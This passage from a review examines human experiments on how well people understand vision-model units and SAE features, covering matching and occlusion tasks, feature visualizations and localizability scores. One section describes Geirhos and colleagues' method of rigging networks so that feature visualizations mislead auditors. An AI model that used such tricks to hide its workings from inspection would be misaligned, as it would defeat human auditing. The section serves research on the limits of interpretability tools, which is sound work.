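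The dataset doesn't include a list of properties that might explain why one unit is easier than another. Its main use is to check automated measures against people's responses. Testing people on every unit of GoogLeNet, a small model with about 7,000 units, would take more than 200,000 responses.

### Less extreme images

The scores near 80% come from the easiest version of the task. Zimmermann and colleagues used the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set. For each unit, they drew the reference images from the 180 photographs that activated it most strongly, and the strongly activating query images from the next 20. Participants therefore had to tell a picture that activated the unit almost as strongly as the examples did from one at the opposite extreme.

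To make the task harder, the experimenters kept the same reference images but chose query images with less extreme activations. They drew the strongly activating query image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one from correspondingly less extreme positions at the low end. Even at the 99th percentile, 1% of the images activate the unit more strongly, which is a large number of images in a collection of this size.

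| Version | Strongly activating query image | Approximate rank among 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the references | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 |

The experimenters ran the harder versions on two models, ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart. With photographs as references, accuracy fell sharply from the easy to the medium version and further as the query images became less extreme. With feature visualizations, accuracy started lower and fell to near chance as the task got harder.

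Almost every unit followed this pattern, but some units' scores fell much more than others', and a unit's score in the easy version was a poor predictor of how much it would fall. Units that had seemed well understood could become hard to predict once the query images were less extreme. The easy test is therefore not a reliable way to pick out a model's interpretable units, because people may not be able to predict the units that pass it in general.

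Researchers commonly name a unit after looking at a page of its top images. The drop in accuracy means that people can use such a page to judge fairly well which other pictures would belong on it, but much less well what the unit does with the remaining 99% of pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is "relatively limited". The harder versions are more relevant to Sharkey and colleagues' standard of prediction on arbitrary inputs, but they still leave out everything between the two ends of the range.

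The drop has at least two possible causes. The unit may respond to different things at moderate activations than at the highest ones, so that its top images mislead people about it. Or participants may have understood the unit correctly, but the query images lacked what it detects. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels covers about 0.1% of the pictures, or roughly 1,300. Suppose a unit responds only to beagles. A query image at the 99th percentile, around rank 12,800, would then contain no beagle, and its activation would come from small influences. Even a person who knows exactly what the unit detects would have to guess. Failing the medium version would be fair evidence that this person cannot predict the unit's every response, but poor evidence that they have misunderstood its role in the network.

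Zimmermann and colleagues considered a related objection, that the harder versions might be unfair. Suppose a unit's activations formed several separate peaks, including a small one at the very top, and each peak corresponded to a different kind of behaviour. The references would all come from the top peak and the harder query images from another, so participants would see examples of one behaviour and answer questions about a different one. To rule this out, they plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units. Each distribution had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so they expect the references and the harder query images to reflect the same kind of behaviour.

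This defence deals with separate peaks, but it is weaker against units that respond to unrelated things. The unit that Olah and colleagues found to respond to cat faces and the fronts of cars might respond to both over the same range of activations. The sum of two smoothly tapering curves also tapers smoothly, so the plot would have a single peak even though the unit responds to at least two subjects. If cats filled the top of the ranking and cars came further down, participants would see nine cats and then have to recognise a car. The 15 units also came from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two models in the difficulty test.

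A smaller flaw in the comparison between versions was that, through an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this part of the study were the same at every level of difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those 63, and accuracy again declined rapidly.

### Whether single units are the right thing to test

All these experiments test people's understanding of one unit at a time. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes each unit represents a feature by itself. They argue that the assumption can't be entirely wrong, because people do much better than chance, but accept that this doesn't rule out other arrangements. If a model spreads a feature over many units, people could fail on every one of those units yet easily understand the feature once someone isolated it.

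The assumption also affects comparisons between models. Colin and colleagues point out that superposition may affect some models more than others, so tests of single units can hide differences in how interpretable the models' features are. The finding that scores stay flat with scale therefore applies only to units. A larger model might have clearer features but spread them over its units in a way that leaves the scores unchanged.

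In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for directions that might be easier to interpret than units. They used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and grouped the pictures by the pattern of activation they produced across an early layer of 256 units. The centre of each group defined a direction. They then used a computed measure of visual similarity to score each unit and direction by how much the five pictures that activated it most resembled one another.

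The directions scored higher than the units. They were also easier to predict in a simulated version of the forced-choice task, with both extreme and less extreme query images. This suggests that people struggle with units partly because experiments test the wrong directions. But the advantage was largest when the program compared images only by colour, and shrank when it compared them by what they showed.

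Klindt and colleagues checked their similarity measure against the human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues collected. Its agreement with people reached 0.71 at best, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure matched people's answers well only in the network's early layers, so Klindt and colleagues limited their search for directions to an early layer. The human answers all concerned single units, so the claim that the new directions are easier for people to understand is based on the similarity measure.

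## Predicting what happens when part of an image is hidden

In the matching task, a participant who thinks a unit detects dog eyes will choose the same image as one who thinks it detects whole dog faces. Their predictions differ only when somebody changes the image, for example by covering the eyes and leaving the rest of the face visible.

Many researchers expected feature visualizations to supply this causal knowledge. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimising an image separates what causes a unit's activation from what merely accompanies the cause. One of their examples shows that a single optimised image can mislead. The image for one InceptionV1 unit had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dog heads. When they optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them, some of the images had no eyes, and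 fur texture looked like a better description. The unit also responded to a photograph of a spoon with roughly the texture and colour of dog fur, which supported that description.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the causal claim on people in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict how an intervention, a deliberate change to the image, will affect the unit's activation.

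### Two copies of one photograph

The experiment used 18 InceptionV1 units, two from each of nine layers, all of which Borowski and colleagues had already tested with the matching task. For each unit, the experimenters searched about 600,000 ImageNet photographs for the ones that activated it most. They made two copies of each selected photograph and covered part of each copy with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the area it covered. The square was 40% as wide as the picture and hid about a sixth of it. One copy had the square where it reduced the unit's activation most, and the other had it where the activation stayed highest.

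The participant sees nine reference images on the left and, on the right, the uncovered photograph above two copies of it, each with a different part hidden. The participant then picks the copy that activates the unit more. For the dog-head unit, one copy might hide the dog's head and the other a piece of lawn. The format otherwise follows the matching task. Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation would have people propose a change themselves, which is harder to run and score.

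A partly covered photograph is an unusual input, so the network might have reacted to the covering square itself. To check, the experimenters compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering, and the two sets overlapped for 97.8% of the images. This suggests that the squares did not seriously disrupt the network, though comparing final labels could miss effects on single units.

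Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, each saw one kind of reference:

- feature visualizations
- the photographs that activate the unit most
- a mixture of five photographs and four feature visualizations
- the same photographs, blurred except for the square that best preserved the activation
- no references at all

The blurred photographs should have been especially helpful, because they point to the part of each example that matters.

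| References | Online participants | Two experts | Average time online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% | 7.1 s |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% | 6.1 s |
| Mixture | 67% | 68% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60% | 62% | 3.9 s |

Participants who saw feature visualizations were correct in about 67% of trials, compared with 60% for participants without references and 50% for guessing. The visualizations therefore added about 7 points, whereas references had added 30 to 40 points in the matching task. Every group with references did significantly better than the group without, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no significant differences among the four kinds of reference.

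Photographs lost the clear advantage they had in the matching task. The researchers also repeated the matching task online with 260 people and nine of the same 18 units, and participants scored 84% with photographs and 65% with feature visualizations. Photographs probably lost this advantage in the occlusion task because their incidental content helps with matching but not when both options show the same scene. But scores in the occlusion task also fell in a narrow range just above the no-reference level, which left less room for any difference to appear.

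The experts were the paper's two first authors. They completed every trial in every condition, so they saw the same images several times, yet they beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 points. Carelessness among online workers therefore cannot explain the low scores. The experts gained 11 points from photographs and 7 from feature visualizations, so there is no sign that practice reveals a hidden advantage of feature visualizations.

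### Doing well without an explanation

People reached 60% without references, which suggests that the photographs themselves contain clues. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well someone would do by following a simple rule and ignoring the references.

Always choosing the copy with the square further from the centre scored 49%, no better than a coin toss. A rule based on contrast scored 63%. Its premise is that covering a plain area, such as blue sky, matters less than covering a varied one. Choosing the copy that hid the region people were less likely to look at, as predicted by a program, scored 61%.

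The remaining rule was to choose the copy that hides less of the main object. Three of the authors judged this by eye and scored 63% on average. In 58 of the 180 pairs they could not settle on a main object, and the analysis treated those as coin tosses. Taking the majority vote of the three raised the score to 70%, which is higher than online participants scored with any references. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a majority vote cancels out individual mistakes. Even so, a person can score in the high sixties without knowing anything about the particular unit, and it may be enough to suspect that units respond to conspicuous things.

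To see whether participants followed such rules, Zimmermann and colleagues compared answers trial by trial using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers. Participants agreed most with the rule about eye-catching regions, with kappa ranging from 0.27 in the group shown feature visualizations to 0.40 in the group shown photographs. They barely agreed with the centre rule. People who saw feature visualizations also agreed less with one another (0.14) than people who saw nothing (0.28). The synthetic images apparently led people to different answers, which the researchers suggest may be because people are more used to natural images.

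Accuracy again depended heavily on the unit. People did very well on a unit in the eighth layer that seems to respond to yellow and black, and clearly worse than chance on one in the second layer. They also tended to do better when the unit's activation differed more between the two copies. For units in one of the two network branches tested, the correlation between accuracy and this difference was 0.49 with feature visualizations and 0.43 with no references. So when the square had a large effect, the answer was often fairly obvious from the photograph alone.

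The experiment doesn't distinguish between eyes and faces as directly as its motivation suggests. A square large enough to cover a dog's face also covers its eyes, so participants would predict the same drop in activation whether they believed the eyes or the face mattered. The experimenters chose the square's two positions to make the difference in activation as large as possible, which gives participants the best chance of success. Separating the two explanations would require positions chosen for that purpose, and probably smaller or irregular patches. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part of the image that matters.

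### Repeating the test with better pictures

The feature visualizations in these experiments came from the 2017 method, which works poorly on newer and deeper networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a replacement called MACO. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average in real photographs and optimises only the phases, which matter more for recognising objects. This prevents the fine, noisy patterns that otherwise dominate the pictures.

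In Fel and colleagues' pilot of the occlusion task, with 42 people, participants without references were right 83% of the time. The square that preserved the activation often lay on the background, so it was obvious which copy had lost something important. For the main experiment, they moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same one. When people already score 83% without references, an explanation can add at most 17 points. The pilot also shows that the score without references must be measured in the same experiment, with the same images.

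In the main experiment, 174 people judged units from three networks. Those who saw images made by the 2017 method did not do significantly better than those who saw none, whereas MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about two or slightly more. This is good evidence that a better picture can improve people's predictions. But the units came from the output layer, where each stands for a labelled class such as "peacock" or "broccoli". A participant who recognised broccoli in the reference images only had to choose the copy with more broccoli showing. The result provides little evidence about units in the middle of a network, which have no such label.

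*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) did test inner units. Its method adjusts an image until the activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real images that excite the unit, rather than maximising the unit's activation. It weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that grass behind an animal, for example, does not appear in the image merely because it is common in the real ones. When 42 people repeated the occlusion task on nine inner units of a ResNet-50, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method.

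These scores are far above the 67% of the original study, but Görgün and colleagues report no condition without references. Given Fel and colleagues' pilot, people might have scored above 80% unaided. The percentages correspond to 126 answers per method, so VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers. The ranking of the methods is plausible, but the experiment can't measure how much people learned from any of them.

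Scores on the matching task can also mislead without a baseline. Colin and colleagues repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which show almost nothing about what strongly activates it. People still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because they could use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the options. Because this baseline differs between models, equal scores on two models can reflect different amounts of understanding.

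All these occlusion experiments tested single units, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also describes the MACO study, warns that studying neurons one at a time may not be advisable. More recent human studies test SAE features, but with other tasks. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people studied two features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, and then predicted how strongly each would respond to new images, but they did not have to predict the effect of changing an image. An occlusion test on SAE features would help show whether people struggled in 2021 because of the pictures they were shown or because single units respond to unrelated things.

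### How feature visualizations can mislead

A participant may also fail because the picture is wrong about the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which feature visualizations have nothing to do with how units treat photographs. In one example, they start with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They add a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Two intermediate units and a new unit $A$ then compute, in essence,

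$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\ F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals the feather unit. During the optimisation of a feature visualization, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals the doughnut unit. Anyone who visualises $A$ sees a doughnut, although on photographs it responds only to feathers. Geirhos and colleagues used the same trick to give a whole layer of InceptionV1 the wrong pictures, and to make units display the Mona Lisa. With the last layer's pictures all altered, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

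A second trick needs no classifier. Feature visualizations activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added extra units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. People who only looked at the visualizations would miss either trick, but a prediction test on real photographs would expose it.

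Few networks contain deliberate traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They tested whether a feature visualization of an output such as "cat" activates the same earlier units as photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

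They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. That goes somewhat beyond the measurement, which covered only output units. A synthetic image can also activate a unit through an unusual path in the network and still show the right object. But the result undermines the assumption that a synthetic image reveals what makes a unit respond to a photograph, and it may help explain why such images did so little to help people predict the effect of covering part of an image.

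There is a mathematical reason for caution as well. A feature visualization shows, at best, the images at which a unit's activation $f$ is highest and lowest. Somebody who always predicts the midpoint between these extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of reading the visualizations can guarantee anything better. For any neural-network unit and any way of turning its visualizations into predictions $\hat{f}$, another unit $f'$ exists that has the same visualizations and satisfies

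$$\max_x\, \lvert f'(x) - \hat{f}(x) \rvert \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

For example, suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1. It might jump up almost at once or stay near 0 until the end, and its extremes would be the same either way. So knowing the extremes doesn't guarantee that someone can tell even whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

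The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may be far from it. People's scores in the matching task show that extremes do carry information about real units. But the theorem's reasoning also applies to top photographs, which also show only one end of the range, and it fits the sharp fall in accuracy when Zimmermann and colleagues later used less extreme query images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and advise against relying on them to audit a model someone else trained. They also recommend looking at photographs alongside the visualizations, but note that a determined developer can manipulate the photographs too.

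## Pointing to a feature and naming it

In the matching task, participants can sometimes find the right image by elimination. In one example from Colin and colleagues, the weak references make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, but it is hard to say what the nine strongly activating photographs have in common.

### Choosing by elimination

Their control experiment with uninformative references shows how well people can do by elimination alone. The table compares those baselines for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 with the scores that Zimmermann and colleagues had reported for the ordinary task.

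| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the points still available | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 has the higher raw score but, as Colin and colleagues point out, subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking.

The reversal itself is fragile, because subtraction is only one way to correct for a baseline. ResNet-50 started at 60%, so the strong references could add at most 40 points, whereas they could add 46.4 points for the transformer. Suppose participants recognise the unit's pattern in a share $k$ of trials and otherwise fall back on elimination, which succeeds with probability $b$. Then

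$$\text{accuracy} = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - b}{1 - b}$$

This is the earlier correction for guessing with $b$ in place of one half. It gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for the transformer, which is a tie. Each baseline also has a margin of error of about two points, so the 3.4-point gap in the subtracted scores could easily be noise. The control shows that a three-point lead in the matching task means little, but it doesn't show that the transformer is easier to understand.

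### Single units against dictionary features

The same group had run into this problem earlier, while testing whether people understand learned directions better than single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments for *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruiting 481 people according to the latest version of the paper. They used 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16, an older convolutional network.

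For each unit they looked for a feature that might be one of its ingredients. They took the 300 photographs that activate the unit most and factorised the activations of the unit's whole layer on those photographs:

$$A \approx ZD^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\quad D \ge 0$$

As in an SAE, each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature and $Z$ holds the feature activations. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative numbers, so features can add together but can't cancel each other out. It suits these layers because their activations are never negative either, while an SAE can learn directions that no real activation could point in. Each dictionary had ten features, and the experimenters kept the one that was most often strongest across the 300 photographs. If a unit responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, the dictionary should ideally separate the two, and the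 participant would see whichever is more common.

Participants did the matching task with either units or dictionary features. Experiment I used the ordinary version. In Experiments II and III, the researchers tried to keep participants from answering by elimination. They chose weak references with the same ImageNet labels as the strong ones, or related labels where necessary. If the strong references show dogs, the weak ones should too, so the participant has to find some other difference.

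| Experiment | Network | Weak references | Single units | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | Any label | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet-50 | Matched labels | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Matched labels | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with dictionary features in all three experiments. On ResNet-50, the lead grew from about five points to nine once the labels matched, so elimination is unlikely to explain the lead. However, after looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues judged the control only partly successful.

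Dictionary features from deeper layers were easier to match in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 between depth and accuracy. For single units, accuracy showed no significant trend with depth. The two networks' single units were about equally easy to match, but ResNet-50's dictionary features were easier than VGG16's. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet-50, whose dictionary features are spread over more units.

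Klindt and colleagues based their claim that directions are clearer than units on a computed similarity measure, and these experiments support it with human answers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey et al., 2025) likewise reports that principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, are more interpretable than neurons.

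Part of the gain may come from asking people to understand less. Someone who understands the cat half of a unit that responds to both cats and cars has learned nothing about its response to cars, and the experiment never tests the other nine features in the dictionary. However, by a gradient-based measure, the chosen features mattered as much as the units did to ResNet-50's outputs, and slightly more to VGG16's. Colin and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to dictionaries learned from a whole layer's activations rather than from one unit's top photographs.

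### Clicking where a feature is

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* drops the forced choice. The researchers trained SAEs on six vision transformers and explained each feature with a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of a photograph and records how the feature's activation changes. An area is hot if the activation tends to be high when that area is visible.

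In the localizability task, the participant sees a new photograph and clicks where the feature should be. Unlike the matching task, this can distinguish people who believe a feature detects dog heads from people who believe it detects fur, since the second group may click on the dog's flank.

The experimenters compute a RISE heatmap for the new photograph, smooth it, and read off the value $v$ at the click. They then find the percentile $p$, the share of the picture's pixels whose values are no higher than $v$. A percentile alone would be hard to compare across features, because some heatmaps have one small hot spot and others are warm nearly everywhere. The score therefore also uses $p_\mu$, the percentile of the heatmap's mean value:

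$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the mean is at percentile 0.7 and the participant clicks on a pixel at percentile 0.9. The click is two thirds of the way from the mean to the top, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2 / 0.3), or about 0.83. A click at percentile 0.35 is halfway between the bottom and the mean, so it scores 0.25.

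Clicking on a spot of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. But a person who clicks at random averages $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.40 in this example and 0.30 if the mean lies at percentile 0.9. Random clicking therefore scores lower on features with small hot spots, so a score of 0.5 does not reflect the same level of understanding for every feature.

People also tend to look at the main object in a photograph rather than click at random, and in this experiment that may be a good strategy. The experimenters drew 559 photographs, each from a different broad category, and tested the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of each one. Such features probably often lie on the object being classified. The instructions did warn participants that the feature was not necessarily about the main object. But Colin and colleagues report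 no scores from people who clicked without seeing an explanation, and in Fel and colleagues' pilot of the occlusion task, people without an explanation scored 83%. Participants can't answer the click task by elimination, but it may still have a baseline that differs between models.

### Describing a feature in words

Other participants saw the same explanations and wrote a short description of each feature, a task the researchers call semanticity. The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways, using networks that turn text or pictures into lists of numbers called embeddings. Two embeddings that point in similar directions have a high cosine similarity, with a maximum of 1.

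Plausibility measures how well a description fits the photographs. The experimenters cut a square of 96 by 96 pixels around the hottest point of each of the nine top photographs. A CLIP model, which can embed both pictures and text, then embeds the nine squares as $v_1,\dots,v_9$ and the description as $t$:

$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\cos(t, v_i)$$

CLIP gives low similarities even to well-matched text and pictures, so the scores range only from 0.13 to 0.35. Descriptions paired with pictures from a different feature average 0.19, which serves as the chance level. Using squares instead of whole photographs favors more precise descriptions. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 with the whole photographs, but 0.261 and 0.29 with the squares.

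Agreement measures whether people independently describe a feature the same way. A language model embeds the descriptions of one feature, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs. If three people write "dog ears", "ears of a dog" and "blue sky", one pair is very similar and two are not, so agreement is low. The researchers chose about 300 features per model for this task, spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest to locate.

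### Six models compared

Few studies compare models in this way. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) complain that nearly all the work on explaining vision models has gone into building and comparing explanation methods, and little into studying how interpretable the models themselves are.

Two of the six models, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, learned from labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of data and then reuse for many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with captions. All four are about the size of ViT-B. The researchers tested features only from the end of each model. They analysed answers from 377 participants across both tasks. The table gives the median for each model, with localizability multiplied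 by 100.

| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Captioned pictures | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Captioned pictures | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

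ViT-B scored significantly higher than every foundation model on both tasks. The rankings from the two tasks were similar, which is reassuring because pointing and writing have little in common. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may do well at their own tasks partly by using features that make little sense to people.

The comparison depends heavily on ViT-B, the only supervised model of that size. Features were no easier to locate in ViT-S than in DINOv3 or CLIP. The supervised models' lead may also be due to the choice of layer. Their features come from the layer just before the output, which training has shaped to separate labelled classes, so features that closely match "peacock" or "broccoli" should be easy to find and name. The foundation models' last layer was not trained to separate such labels, so testing earlier layers might narrow the gap.

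### The heatmaps and the judge

Clicks are scored only against the RISE heatmaps, which can show a feature in the wrong place. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from HSIC, which also works by altering parts of the picture. The hottest points in the HSIC maps had median scores of 89 to 95 on the RISE maps, so their results largely agree on where a feature is strongest.

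Rescoring the clicks made the results worse for every model, by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from about six points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The correlation between the two rankings of the models was 0.71, which is not significant for six models ($p = 0.11$). The researchers say that the broad ordering holds, which is fair for ViT-B at the top and for DINOv2 and SigLIP at the bottom. But supervised models no longer have a general advantage over foundation models in this task.

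The SAEs may have affected the comparison too. They reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the supervised models' activations, compared with 80% for DINOv2 and 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues point out that ViT-S and ViT-B have equally good reconstructions but different scores, so reconstruction can't fully explain the differences in score. Across all six models, however, the published figures give a correlation of −0.76 between reconstruction and localizability. SAEs that reconstruct less may omit the features that are hardest to understand.

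When the researchers trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start, between half and 84% of the original features reappeared. Counting only those features changed the localizability scores by at most 3.3 points, so randomness in SAE training explains little of the ranking.

The description task uses a CLIP model as the judge, and CLIP is also one of the six models being tested, so the judge might give higher scores to descriptions of features like its own. To check, Colin and colleagues scored every description again with six other image-text models. A supervised model came first and SigLIP last every time, even when SigLIP was the judge. The order of the other four models was less stable, and with one judge CLIP ranked well below both DINO models.

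All seven judges learned to match pictures with text, so they may all give higher scores to descriptions that name ordinary objects. A more serious limitation is that plausibility compares a description with photographs the participant has just seen. If nine top photographs all show birds, "birds" will score well even when the feature responds only to feathers. Participants who make the same mistake will also agree with one another. A description can therefore score well without being true of the model, as with plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Testing whether it is true would require using it to predict the feature's activations on new images, as forward simulation does.

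### Why some models have clearer features

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that correlate with clear features. Localizability did not correlate significantly with how well the models classified pictures (−0.48), divided scenes into regions (−0.54) or grouped the parts of an object (0.12). They conclude that interpretability is "orthogonal" to performance.

Six models are too few to support such a strong statement. With six points, a correlation must be larger than about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval around −0.48 runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong trade-off to a moderate benefit. The correlation between plausibility and scene division was −0.77, which is not significant but doesn't suggest that the two are unrelated.

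The strongest positive result concerns locality, meaning how far a feature's activation concentrates on a small part of the picture. The researchers measured it on the heatmaps with a formula by Hoyer. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels,

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 0 if every pixel is equally hot and 1 if a single pixel has all the heat. In a picture of 100 pixels, heat spread evenly over 25 of them gives (10 − 5) / 9, or 0.56, and heat spread over four gives 0.89.

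Models with more local features had higher localizability (a correlation of 0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82), probably because people can see where to look when a hot spot is small but have to guess what a large area has in common when it is diffuse. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on the click task.

The confidence interval around 0.91 still runs from about 0.38 to 0.99. The measurement is also partly circular, because the same kind of heatmap is used to calculate the locality score, help explain the feature to participants and judge whether their clicks are correct. The agreement score doesn't use heatmaps, so its correlation with locality is the most independent of the three, but it was only just significant ($p = 0.048$). Hoyer's formula also ignores whether the hot pixels are adjacent. A second measure,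 based on how well the heatmaps compress, partly captures whether they are adjacent, and it correlated significantly only with agreement.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no such link for single units. Within individual networks, the correlations between people's matching scores and how sharply a unit's activation stood out from its surroundings ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. Both findings can be true, because only the clicking task rewards people for knowing where a feature is. The 2023 study also compared units within a model, whereas the 2026 study compared the averages of whole models, which may differ in many other ways. Comparing locality with click scores feature by feature, within each of the six models, would give hundreds of data points instead of six and show whether local features are easier.

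### Models trained to see similarity as people do

People may also understand a model better if its measure of similarity matches theirs. Researchers often test this by showing people three pictures, asking which is the odd one out, and checking whether the same picture is the odd one out in the model's activations. The tests can be fine-grained, involving subtle differences such as those between two species of butterfly, or coarse-grained, involving broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass.

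In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre found that the six models hardly differed on fine-grained similarity. The models agreed with people in 84% to 88% of cases, and this agreement did not predict localizability. On coarse-grained similarity, they agreed with people in only 41% to 51% of cases, where guessing gives 33%, and the models that agreed more also had features that were easier to locate (correlation 0.84, $p = 0.036$).

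*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports this figure as a rank correlation, but 0.84 is the ordinary correlation between the published scores. The rank correlation is 0.77, which is not significant ($p \approx 0.10$). A second set of coarse-grained judgments gave 0.71, also not significant. The researchers tested more than 30 correlations of this kind, so one or two would probably have looked significant by chance.

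Changing a model and testing it again gives better evidence than comparing six different models. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the click task on DINOv2 and on a version that other researchers had trained further on human similarity judgments. The median score was 71.2 for the original and 86.8 for the retrained version, about as high as ViT-B. DINOv3 had a median of 78.1, which was not significantly better than the original DINOv2.

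The retraining used fine-grained judgments, the kind that did not predict interpretability across the six models. Those models may have been too similar on this measure for any effect to show. Retraining raised DINOv2's agreement with people from 86.8% to 95.5%, far outside the range of the six. The retrained model's features also looked more local and less dependent on context, so the improvement in interpretability may be due to locality rather than to human-like judgments of similarity. Participants did not describe these features in words, and they could have clicked accurately on a small, well-defined spot without knowing what it stood for.

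Retraining also lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet from 84% to 77%. Colin and colleagues suggest that losing context may have caused the drop. A feature that responds to a whole scene is hard to point to, but it may help a classifier distinguish a wolf in the snow from a husky on a sofa.

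## Testing the features of language models with human readers

The first experiments on whether people understand a text model's internal components used lists of words. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) studied topic models, which give every word a probability in each topic and describe each document as a mixture of topics. Researchers commonly assumed that the topics were meaningful to people, but they judged the models by other measures, such as how well they predicted the words of new documents.

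### The word that does not belong

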